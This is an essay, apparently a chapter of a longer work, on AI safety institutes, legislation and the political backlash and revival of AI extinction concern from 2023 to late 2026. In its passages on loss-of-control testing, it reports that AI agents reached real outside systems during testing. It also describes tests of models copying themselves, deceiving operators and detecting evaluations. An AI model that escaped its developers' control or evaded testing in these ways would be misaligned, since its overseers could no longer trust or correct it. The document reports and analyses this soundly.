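Britain and the United States each announced an *AI safety institute* at the summit, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the British institute was the first in the world and would build the public sector's ability to do safety testing and research. Other governments followed in 2024.

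| Body | Began | Where it sat | Legal basis at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | Science and technology ministry | Decision of ministers |
| United States | November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Decision of the Commerce Department |
| Japan | February 2024 | A government information-technology agency | Government decision |
| Singapore | May 2024 | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation |
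| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation ministry | Government decision |
| South Korea | November 2024 | A state electronics research institute | Covered by an AI law that parliament passed in December |
| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision; enforces part of the AI Act |

The British institute had by far the most money. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million in April 2023, a month before the extinction statement. That sum alone was more than fifteen times what the Future of Life Institute's competition had paid out in 2015. The government had originally intended the money partly to help Britain develop its own AI models. The taskforce turned towards severe risks under its chairman, Ian Hogarth, an investor who had published an essay that April on slowing down the race to "God-like AI". By May 2024 the institute had more than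 30 technical researchers.

Congress gave the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, and Canada promised C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year. By comparison, training GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, according to Altman. Both commitments are small for a government, and a finance minister looking for savings could easily cut them.

Of these institutes, only the EU's office could give companies orders. The others tested models with the companies' permission, which a company could withdraw without breaking any law. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and by the end of the year the British and American institutes had jointly tested a model from each company.

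The EU's AI Office had stronger powers. The final AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models, which the 2021 proposal had left out. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Commission will be able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The act's introductory notes give a long list of examples of such risks, including loss of control and models that copy themselves.

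The institutes' work was a similar mixture. The British institute planned tests in four areas: dangerous uses such as weapons and hacking, harm to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. The tests for loss of control were meant to find out whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist human intervention. Bostrom had argued that a capable machine with a badly specified goal would behave in similar ways. The institute published its first results, on five models, in May 2024. Several models answered questions in chemistry and biology about as well as people with doctorates, and simple tricks got past the safeguards of all five. None could plan and carry out long tasks without help, which a machine would have to do to escape human control.

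The American institute concentrated on standards and national security, including the risk that people would use AI to develop weapons or attack computer networks. Its head of safety, Paul Christiano, had worked on existential risk for years and was first author on the 2017 paper in which people taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. Japan's institute published a guide to evaluating AI that mostly covers issues such as false information, fairness, privacy and security.

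At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten governments and the EU agreed to link their safety institutes. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, and its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, mainly because of fraud, impersonation and sexual abuse. In their first joint test, they checked a Meta model for general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Neither the research funding nor the test concerned extinction. The fear of extinction helped persuade politicians, particularly in Britain, that safety institutes should exist, but most of the institutes' daily work concerned smaller and more immediate harms.

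That mixture makes the fad forecast harder to score, because the forecast is about existential risk. The British institute's programme on loss of control clearly counts against it, as do some of the American and European rules and appointments, but the tests of language skills do not.

### What the forecasters had got wrong by the end of 2024

Hagemann was right in 2017 that the dread was about to fade, but it later returned on a larger scale. Hanson's interval of about three decades between scares also failed to hold, since the open letter of 2015 and the statement of 2023 were only eight years apart. The two years of heavy attention could still have been another peak, but they ruled out the simplest version of the forecast, in which the subject fades once and then stays marginal.

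Hanson's fear that early warnings would make people ignore later ones was first tested in 2023, and it did not come true that year. Journalists, prime ministers and many AI researchers took the new warnings more seriously than the old ones, and hardly anyone in power dismissed them because Hawking and Musk had raised false alarms. Hinton and Bengio grew more worried as the machines improved, which suggests that the people who had called the worry premature were closer to right than those who had called it a panic. Ng and LeCun remained unconvinced.

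It was too early to judge the forecast by Grady and Castro. In their model, official concern is a symptom of rising panic, so a summit and half a dozen new institutes are consistent with it. Concern that persisted after people had become used to the technology would count against the forecast. By the end of 2024 ChatGPT had some 300 million weekly users, and the conditions for the third stage, deflating fears, were in place.

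In April 2024 Oxford University closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, one of the four institutes that had existed before the alarm, after years of conflict over its administration. It closed even though the public had not lost interest and donors had not abandoned it. Governments had meanwhile created bodies of their own, which would have seemed a distant prospect in 2015. These might not last, because a later government could abolish them with the same kind of simple decision that created them.

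The first test came in Britain, where the Labour Party replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. This is only mild evidence against the forecast, because Labour had supported the institute in opposition and had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. The American institute faced a harder test. Bills to establish it in law had not passed, and Donald Trump won the presidential election two weeks before the international network met in San Francisco.

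## Political backlash against AI safety, 2024 to early 2026

In California, five weeks before Trump's election in 2024, people who worried about extinction from AI suffered their first big political defeat. Over the next year and a half, governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of summits and institutes, investors paid to defeat politicians who wanted AI rules, and Trump cancelled part of what Biden had begun. These events are the best evidence since the release of ChatGPT for the forecast that the worry would be a passing fad.

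### The veto of SB 1047

The California bill SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to write plans for preventing catastrophes and send them to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. Developers would also have needed a way to turn off any model they controlled.

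Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, while Ng and LeCun opposed it. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) listed Google, Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, and Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed the extinction statement sixteen months before the veto.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) objected to regulating models by their cost and size, because the bill would have applied strict standards to a large model doing harmless work and missed a small, specialised one that might be just as dangerous. This objection has some merit, since a small model trained on biological data could help someone make a weapon. The bill used size because nobody can measure a model's abilities before training it, and larger models have usually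 been more capable.

Newsom wrote that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. The veto is therefore poor evidence that politicians had lost interest, though it shows that opponents could now stop a bill that the legislature had passed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which supported the bill, promised in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to keep working on AI safety laws.

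### The case that the panic had peaked

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, suggested in December 2023 that the campaign about existential risk might backfire in 2024. In May 2024, she, Thierer and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, set out the historical argument in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. They reprinted Grady and Castro's curve of the panic cycle and predicted that "the doomsaying will not stay this dominant".

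Most of their figures show the worry growing, and they didn't claim that it had peaked. They counted over 90 AI bills by mid-2023, and nearly 600 in the states and nearly 100 in Congress by April 2024. They also cited Monmouth University polls in which the share of Americans at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence rose from 44 per cent in 2015 to 56 per cent in 2023.

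Like Thierer in 2013, they attributed the panic to people who gain from it, in this case campaigners, AI companies and editors. A Guardian editor reported that a feature on the worst AI might do attracted five times as many readers as one on the best. This may well explain why the coverage was so lurid. But these incentives did not disappear in 2024, so they give more reason to expect the worry to last than to pass.

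The primer's best evidence against taking the alarm at face value comes from interviews by the researchers Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec with early signatories of the 2023 pause letter. Most of those interviewed did not expect the letter's apocalyptic scenario, and many cared far more about present problems.

The primer's main historical example is less convincing. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the close of the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. He was wrong, which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues credit to voluntary and mostly peaceful management of nuclear risk. But governments also signed binding treaties and sent inspectors to nuclear sites, and the fear behind Russell's prediction was not a fad, since people still worry about nuclear war.

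By December 2024 Weiss-Blatt was more confident. In her review of the year, Techdirt's *2024* (2024), she wrote that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down". She offered four pieces of evidence:

- Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the EU's AI Act, admitted that its bar might be too high.
- Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, complained in a report for the EU that regulation held back young technology companies.
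- Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- Trump's nominees cared more about American dynamism, and a House task force advised Congress not to burden developers without clear, demonstrable risk.

All of this evidence concerns politicians and regulation. Weiss-Blatt did not count articles, searches or worried people, so she showed that the campaigners were losing political battles but not that the public was losing interest. Mazzini and Draghi weren't talking about extinction. Weiss-Blatt's account also differs from the panic cycle, in which fear falls because consumers get used to a product. She describes campaigners demanding extreme laws and politicians coming to regret having listened to them.

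Weiss-Blatt also estimated that the movement had received $1.6 billion and grown to hundreds of organisations, which is evidence against its being a fad that leaves no lasting institutions. She conceded that the cycle had not yet reached its "point of reckoning". Her review forecast American politics better, because the change of mood she described in Washington became policy within weeks.

### Biden's order and Vance's speech

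On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to report the results of their safety tests. Congress had never written this requirement into law, so Trump could end it without Congress. Three days later he ordered his advisers to write an action plan for American dominance in AI.

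Vice-President JD Vance presented the new policy abroad on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third meeting in the series that began at Bletchley. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), he said he would talk about opportunity rather than safety, which he described as the theme of an earlier summit. He argued that restricting AI now would favour established companies and paralyse a promising technology. His best-known line was that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He also said this did not mean that all concerns about safety should "go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

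The R Street Institute, the free-market think tank that employs Thierer, welcomed Vance's speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. A critic of technopanics could fairly claim that his side had won over the White House, which Kamala Harris had represented at Bletchley fifteen months earlier.

But Vance was attacking several things at once. The European laws he criticised by name concern online content and personal data, and one of his four main points was about ideological bias and censorship. To many American conservatives, "AI safety" had come to mean rules about what a chatbot may say, so their hostility to the phrase doesn't show what they thought about losing control of a superintelligence.

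About 60 countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and national security, so its refusal is little evidence that it cared less about severe risks.

### The institutes under new names

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would study weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, but not bias or freedom of speech. It gained a team on criminal misuse, but Kyle promised that its work "won't change".

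Some observers doubted this. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated an observation that the government's recent plan for growth never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) treated the institute's new partnership with a defence laboratory as a turn towards the military use of AI. But UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement, supports Kyle's version, since it cites Bengio's international report on the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals.

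The institute's later work still covered loss of control over AI, which is the kind of risk that "safety" had meant at Bletchley. Its budget was more than £60 million a year, and its technical staff grew from about 30 in May 2024 to over 100. In July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, with contributions from other governments and companies. In December 2025 it reported results from tests of more than 30 models, including tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself onto other computers without permission. The best models succeeded on about 5 per cent of these tasks in 2023 and about 60 per cent in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and the institute had no evidence that a model had really tried to escape.

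The American institute changed more. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that the centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The word "demonstrable" excludes risks such as losing control of a superintelligence, which nobody can demonstrate before one exists.

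Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, Carvao (2025) saw a turn from long-term risk towards speed and global competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, a spokesman for a group that lobbies for AI rules, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carvao seems closer to the truth. A presentation by the centre's parent agency, NIST (2026), lists five areas of work, which do not include loss of control: spreading AI through the American economy, helping American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The centre continued to test models, but its most prominent report of 2025 was a critical evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

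Congress still gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 budget year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, the same ceiling as two years earlier. Other counts differ a little, and IFP, a Washington think tank, put the centre's operating budget at $15 million. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop (2026) reported. The administration then asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). The administration justified the increase by the need for innovation and American dominance.

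Both institutes survived a change of government, which the fad forecast gave no reason to expect. The British institute kept its purpose, while the American one lost part of its own. The administration that had removed "safety" from the American institute's name wanted to more than double its budget.

### The action plan, campaign money and state laws

Trump's AI Action Plan came out on 23 July 2025 with more than 90 proposals, most of them about building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American AI. The plan also includes government tests of advanced models for national security risks, and research on understanding and controlling AI systems, because even experts often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer. These parts are small and do not mention extinction, but Trump's officials evidently thought unpredictable AI systems were worth some attention, even while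 they campaigned against people who talked about doom.

The industry began to spend heavily on elections the following month. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that started with more than $100 million. It wanted a single set of light national rules instead of different laws in each state. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

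In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even the moratorium's main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted with the majority. Many senators were also thinking of children, musicians or the rights of states rather than extinction. The vote shows that few senators wanted to defend the moratorium in public, but it is little evidence of how many feared superintelligence.

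Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws tried again in the autumn and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that had them. The order could not repeal state laws, which stayed in force unless a court or Congress decided otherwise. It was still a serious threat to AI regulation, because the states had passed most of the American rules on AI.

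### The India summit and Anthropic's pledge

The fourth AI summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026 as the AI Impact Summit. Its organisers cared mainly about economic development and giving poorer countries access to AI, and safety was one of seven themes. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration. Kratsios told the meeting that the US government totally rejected global governance of AI. Someone who compared only the summits' names and agendas could conclude that governments lost interest in the danger in little more than two years.

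Altman also said in New Delhi that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and suggested that the world might need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI. Such a forecast would have been big news in the opening speeches at Bletchley, but in New Delhi it shared attention with announcements of new data centres.

A few days later Anthropic dropped its best-known safety commitment. Since 2023 it had promised to pause the development of more dangerous models if it could not make them safe enough. Under a new version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. The company argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on. It also said that governments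 had come to care more about growth and competition, and that safety had made little progress in Washington.

Anthropic's dropping of the pledge is stronger evidence for the fad forecast than a renamed office. The pledge came out of the worry about catastrophic AI, and it lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic was still worried when it dropped the pledge, since it had just spent $20 million on the opposite political cause. It did so partly because it no longer expected governments to hold its rivals to the same standard.

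### The laws that passed anyway

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by state senator Scott Wiener. In December, about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws, New York governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the bill that had made Bores a target. In Europe, the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply in August.

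| Rules | Start | Main duties for the largest developers | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks; report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a similar plan; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |

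SB 53 is much weaker than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it creates no special liability for catastrophes. Its full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for whom a fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Opponents of the 2024 bill had reduced what companies must do, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk still includes a model that escapes its developer's control.

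The EU's code for general-purpose models lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must examine, along with weapons, cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Europe also had a backlash, but it affected other rules more. The European Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for AI in February 2025, and in November it proposed to delay the strict duties for AI in areas such as hiring and lending. It left the duties on systemic risks largely as they were. One would have expected the opposite if fear of catastrophe had been the fad and concern about present harms had been the serious one.

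Bengio's review of the risks also continued, with the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, involving more than 100 experts from some 30 countries. The second report, which the United States did not endorse, warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests less reliable.

### Fading and backlash

When a fad ends, newspapers stop covering the subject, supporters lose interest, and nobody bothers to argue against it. In a backlash, opponents care enough to organise, raise money and win votes. Either can lead to a vetoed bill or a renamed office, so an observer can't tell from these events alone which one is under way.

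Opponents' behaviour is a better guide to whether concern about extinction has lasted. Between 2017 and 2021 no company needed a political committee to fight laws about catastrophic AI, because no legislature was close to passing one. By 2025 investors thought such laws likely enough to put tens of millions of dollars into preventing them. Some of that money was aimed at other rules, such as those on discrimination, so not all of it reflects concern about extinction. But the choice of Bores as the first target suggests that safety laws were a high priority.

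Critics on the other side complained that the worry had too much influence. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that in the United States, Britain and the EU "the political energy clusters around future, speculative systems". That is hard to believe of Washington after Vance's speech, but the complaint suggests that the worry had not been forgotten.

Seth Baum, who directs the small Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, anticipated something like this backlash in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*. He defined politicised scepticism as doubt voiced in public for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. His model was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s avoided regulation by insisting that the science on cancer was unsettled. Baum found little politicised scepticism about superintelligence in 2018, but expected more if regulation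 began to threaten AI companies' profits.

He thought it might work even better than it had for tobacco. The people who understand AI best often work for the companies that sell it, whereas tobacco farmers were not the ones judging the evidence on cancer. Many computer scientists already doubted that superintelligence was possible, and others could make use of their sincere doubts. No experiment can settle whether a machine that does not yet exist would be dangerous. Some of the companies also control the search engines and social networks where people would follow the debate.

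Baum was right that threatened profits would produce organised opposition, but less accurate about what the opponents would say. He expected companies to spread doubt about whether superintelligence was possible or dangerous, but Leading the Future talked mostly about jobs, China and the confusion of fifty different state laws. OpenAI's leaders could hardly deny that superintelligence was coming while telling investors they would build it. Baum was also careful not to say that the sceptics were wrong. A company's motive for repeating an argument is not evidence against it, and Hagemann and Thierer had opposed AI rules years before the big political money arrived.

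Baum treats organised opposition as a sign that a worry has become important, because nobody pays to defeat an idea that legislators ignore. A defender of the forecast that AI risk would be a fad can reply that opposition may still remove an issue from politics. American opponents of Prohibition, with money from some of the country's richest families, won its repeal in 1933, and a national ban on alcohol never became a serious political issue again. Something similar could happen to AI risk without a public debate. Officials would learn to avoid the word "safety", researchers would describe their work as something else, and reporters would have fewer speeches and laws to write about. After a few years, this silence would be hard to distinguish from a loss of interest.

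Opposition can also stop an institution's work on a problem that the public still worries about. In 1996 Congress, under pressure from the gun lobby, took away the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's money for studying gun injuries and barred it from promoting gun control. The agency largely avoided the subject for more than twenty years, although Americans still cared about shootings. In early 2026 the American AI institute's situation was closer to this case than to Prohibition, because it had kept its office and budget but no longer listed loss of control among its priorities.

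By February 2026 the opponents of AI safety laws had not won a victory like the repeal of Prohibition. After the 2024 veto, supporters passed a weaker bill, and both sides were raising money for the November congressional elections. If the opponents won later, the forecasters who called the worry a fad would be right about the outcome but not about the reason. Hagemann, Grady and Castro expected people to calm down as they got used to AI, and did not predict that this would take a $100 million campaign.

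## The return of extinction warnings in 2026

On 29 April 2026 Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent senator from Vermont, hosted American and Chinese scientists for a livestreamed discussion of whether AI could end humanity. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), he cited the 2023 extinction statement and complained of "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. One of his guests was Max Tegmark, who had signed the 2014 article with Hawking and now put the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI at probably well above 20 per cent. By mid-September senators of both parties were discussing the danger in public, and the president was posting about it.

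### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In mid-2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) reached real outside systems while their developers were testing them. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in July, and by mid-September more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had called for more government regulation, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

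In August Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended regulation and his company's habit of talking about the risks of its own products in a long post on X. The investor David Sacks, an ally of Trump, accused him of wanting the AI equivalent of the offices that issue American driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported the charge and pointed out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

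This was still mostly an argument among people who followed AI until 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and made it national news. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. His posts, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, accuse both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers toned this down for the press.

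Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He was hopeful that recent incidents had made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what its makers intend) and did not resign, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He said the risk from present models was low, but he worried about *recursive self-improvement* (essentially Good's intelligence explosion), in which AI systems help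 to build better ones. He said this self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

A colleague, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years and that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. But in its August risk assessment, Anthropic still rated the chance of automated research leading to a catastrophe as low, though it was less confident of this than before and saw early signs that progress was speeding up.

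Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported on 10 September that Coxon's warning had received 142 million views on X within about a day and a half. Some of the press soon merged his statement with Hubinger's. *Vance pune capăt nebuniei cu „AI care va distruge omenirea”* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian article based on the New York Post, attributed to the former employee a risk of more than 10 per cent by 2030. Coxon had given that date but no probability. The probability came from Hubinger, who gave it for a period that runs to 2036.

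Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Geoffrey Hinton, by then a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was "not unreasonable" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). His agreement shows that the estimate was not eccentric, but it adds little support if it rests on the same argument as Hubinger's. Coxon conceded a week later that it was very hard to convey specific scenarios in which AI kills everyone, and that he needed to work on explaining this. He also said that the risk could fall to zero if development slowed down, which would take radical action. Both remarks appear in Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian.

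### Amodei's essay and the other company heads

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, which many people doubted. He wanted companies to coordinate to improve their models more slowly while governments introduced American and then global rules. He also wanted more outside observers inside the laboratories.

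In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause because it thought less careful developers would carry on without it. Amodei's essay addressed this problem. If each company wants everyone to slow down but fears doing so alone, all of them will keep racing, and only an agreement they can verify will change that. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the call to slow down but criticised companies that would act responsibly only if others did. A company that slows down unconditionally may fall behind, though Altman's position sounds more principled than Amodei's.

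The Tribune's *Don’t build “Frankenstein” and then ask for government regulation* also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who endorsed Amodei's call. Musk, who now had his own AI company, asked for stricter government oversight too. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested instead that all laboratories should use most of their computing power to serve customers rather than pursue recursive self-improvement.

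The suspicion from 2023 that AI companies were using the warnings as advertising returned. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked by the posts but thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", because Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. But marketing is a poor explanation for a resignation, and investors are less likely to be impressed by a powerful product if they expect governments to restrict it. Axios described the laboratories as "in full panic" about losing control of the politics, with both parties rushing to slow or stop AI.

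### Trump, Vance and the White House accord

On 10 September, reporters asked Trump whether he had any concerns that AI might lead to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He said he worried that China might win the race, although he put the American lead at about a year. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That week he also called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a hoax.

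Vice-President Vance dismissed the calls for regulation more carefully. He found it odd that so many companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared their request to a Trojan horse. He feared rules that would exempt the biggest companies from competition law and let them behave like a cartel. He said he saw no evidence that AI would destroy human life, and that the slow erosion of privacy worried him much more than killer robots. On a podcast he told the laboratories, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," which, taken literally, went further than anything Amodei had asked for. He added that if they would not stop, they should at least give other companies the tools to defend themselves against it.

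In the same interview, Vance said that everyone he knew considered Amodei sincere, and that regulatory capture (companies shaping rules to suit themselves) was not Amodei's motive. That weakens the Trojan horse argument against Amodei, though sincere people can also propose rules that happen to help their own firms. Digi24 noted that Vance, unlike Trump, was at least willing to consider that AI might be a real risk.

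Neither man argued that people should ignore the new warnings because Hawking and Musk had been wrong in 2014. Hanson had expected that kind of "crying wolf" effect. Trump's talk of a hoax is closer to the politicised scepticism Baum had predicted, except that it came from the president while several companies asked for rules.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Fifteen days earlier, he had written that a strong president was enough of a guardrail. The Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, carried by WPXI, that the accord is voluntary and allows for later regulation. It consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, which Trump called "self-policing". The government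 also had a voluntary arrangement that let intelligence agencies examine frontier models before release, according to TVW, a public affairs channel in Washington state.

The accord restored, on a voluntary basis, some of the outside scrutiny that Trump had ended when he revoked Biden's order. Like the open letter of 2015, it was mild enough for people who disagreed about the danger to sign, and its direct effect on safety may be small. It matters to the forecast that extinction worries would be a passing fad because a president who called the danger a hoax still found it useful to be seen dealing with it.

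Other governments also took up the subject. The European Commission called for global rules in the second week of September. Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, and on 25 September the American side announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called a dialogue on AI. The wording differed partly because Trump's administration had begun to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". After the November elections Trump declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", as MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported, and offered to work with states that wanted to profit from it. Counts of how often newspapers use the term need to allow for this broader usage.

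### Congress and the midterm elections

Members of Congress reacted to Coxon within a day. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, spoke of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Representative Ted Lieu revived his proposal for a kill switch to shut down a dangerous AI system. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the 2025 attempt to stop states from enforcing AI laws, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that guardrails were needed.

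Later in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would prohibit developing superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency. In October, Democratic leaders of House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and to report cases where their AI had done things its designers did not intend. The leaders wanted these reports within 48 hours of detection, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

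On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, gave the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They thought voters had apparently given lawmakers a mandate to address AI, citing an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

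The mandate is less clear than that, because the question combined two subjects. Many voters were angry about data centres driving up electricity prices, and Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, listed those prices among his priorities at an event two days after the vote. He could address them without doing anything about superintelligence. The Reuters report *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026) describes Democratic plans that cover both concerns, as well as liability for harm from AI products.

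Several proposals do deal with very capable systems:

- Senator Maria Cantwell, who was in line to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wanted enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory reports of incidents.
- Representative Lori Trahan drafted a bill under which developers would be liable when an AI system does something that would be unlawful for a person to do.
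- Trahan was also rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she had written with a Republican, Jay Obernolte. The new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.
- More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to work out the causes when an AI system malfunctions and to advise Congress on its response.

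By late 2026, a member of Congress had proposed auditing recursive self-improvement, which in 2015 had been a topic for philosophers and a session at a conference in Puerto Rico.

None of these bills was likely to become law soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both houses, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join the Democrats. Democrats could instead attach AI rules to a must-pass budget or defence bill, or question company heads under oath at hearings. But they disagreed about how much to require, and some future committee chairs were lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take over part of their work.

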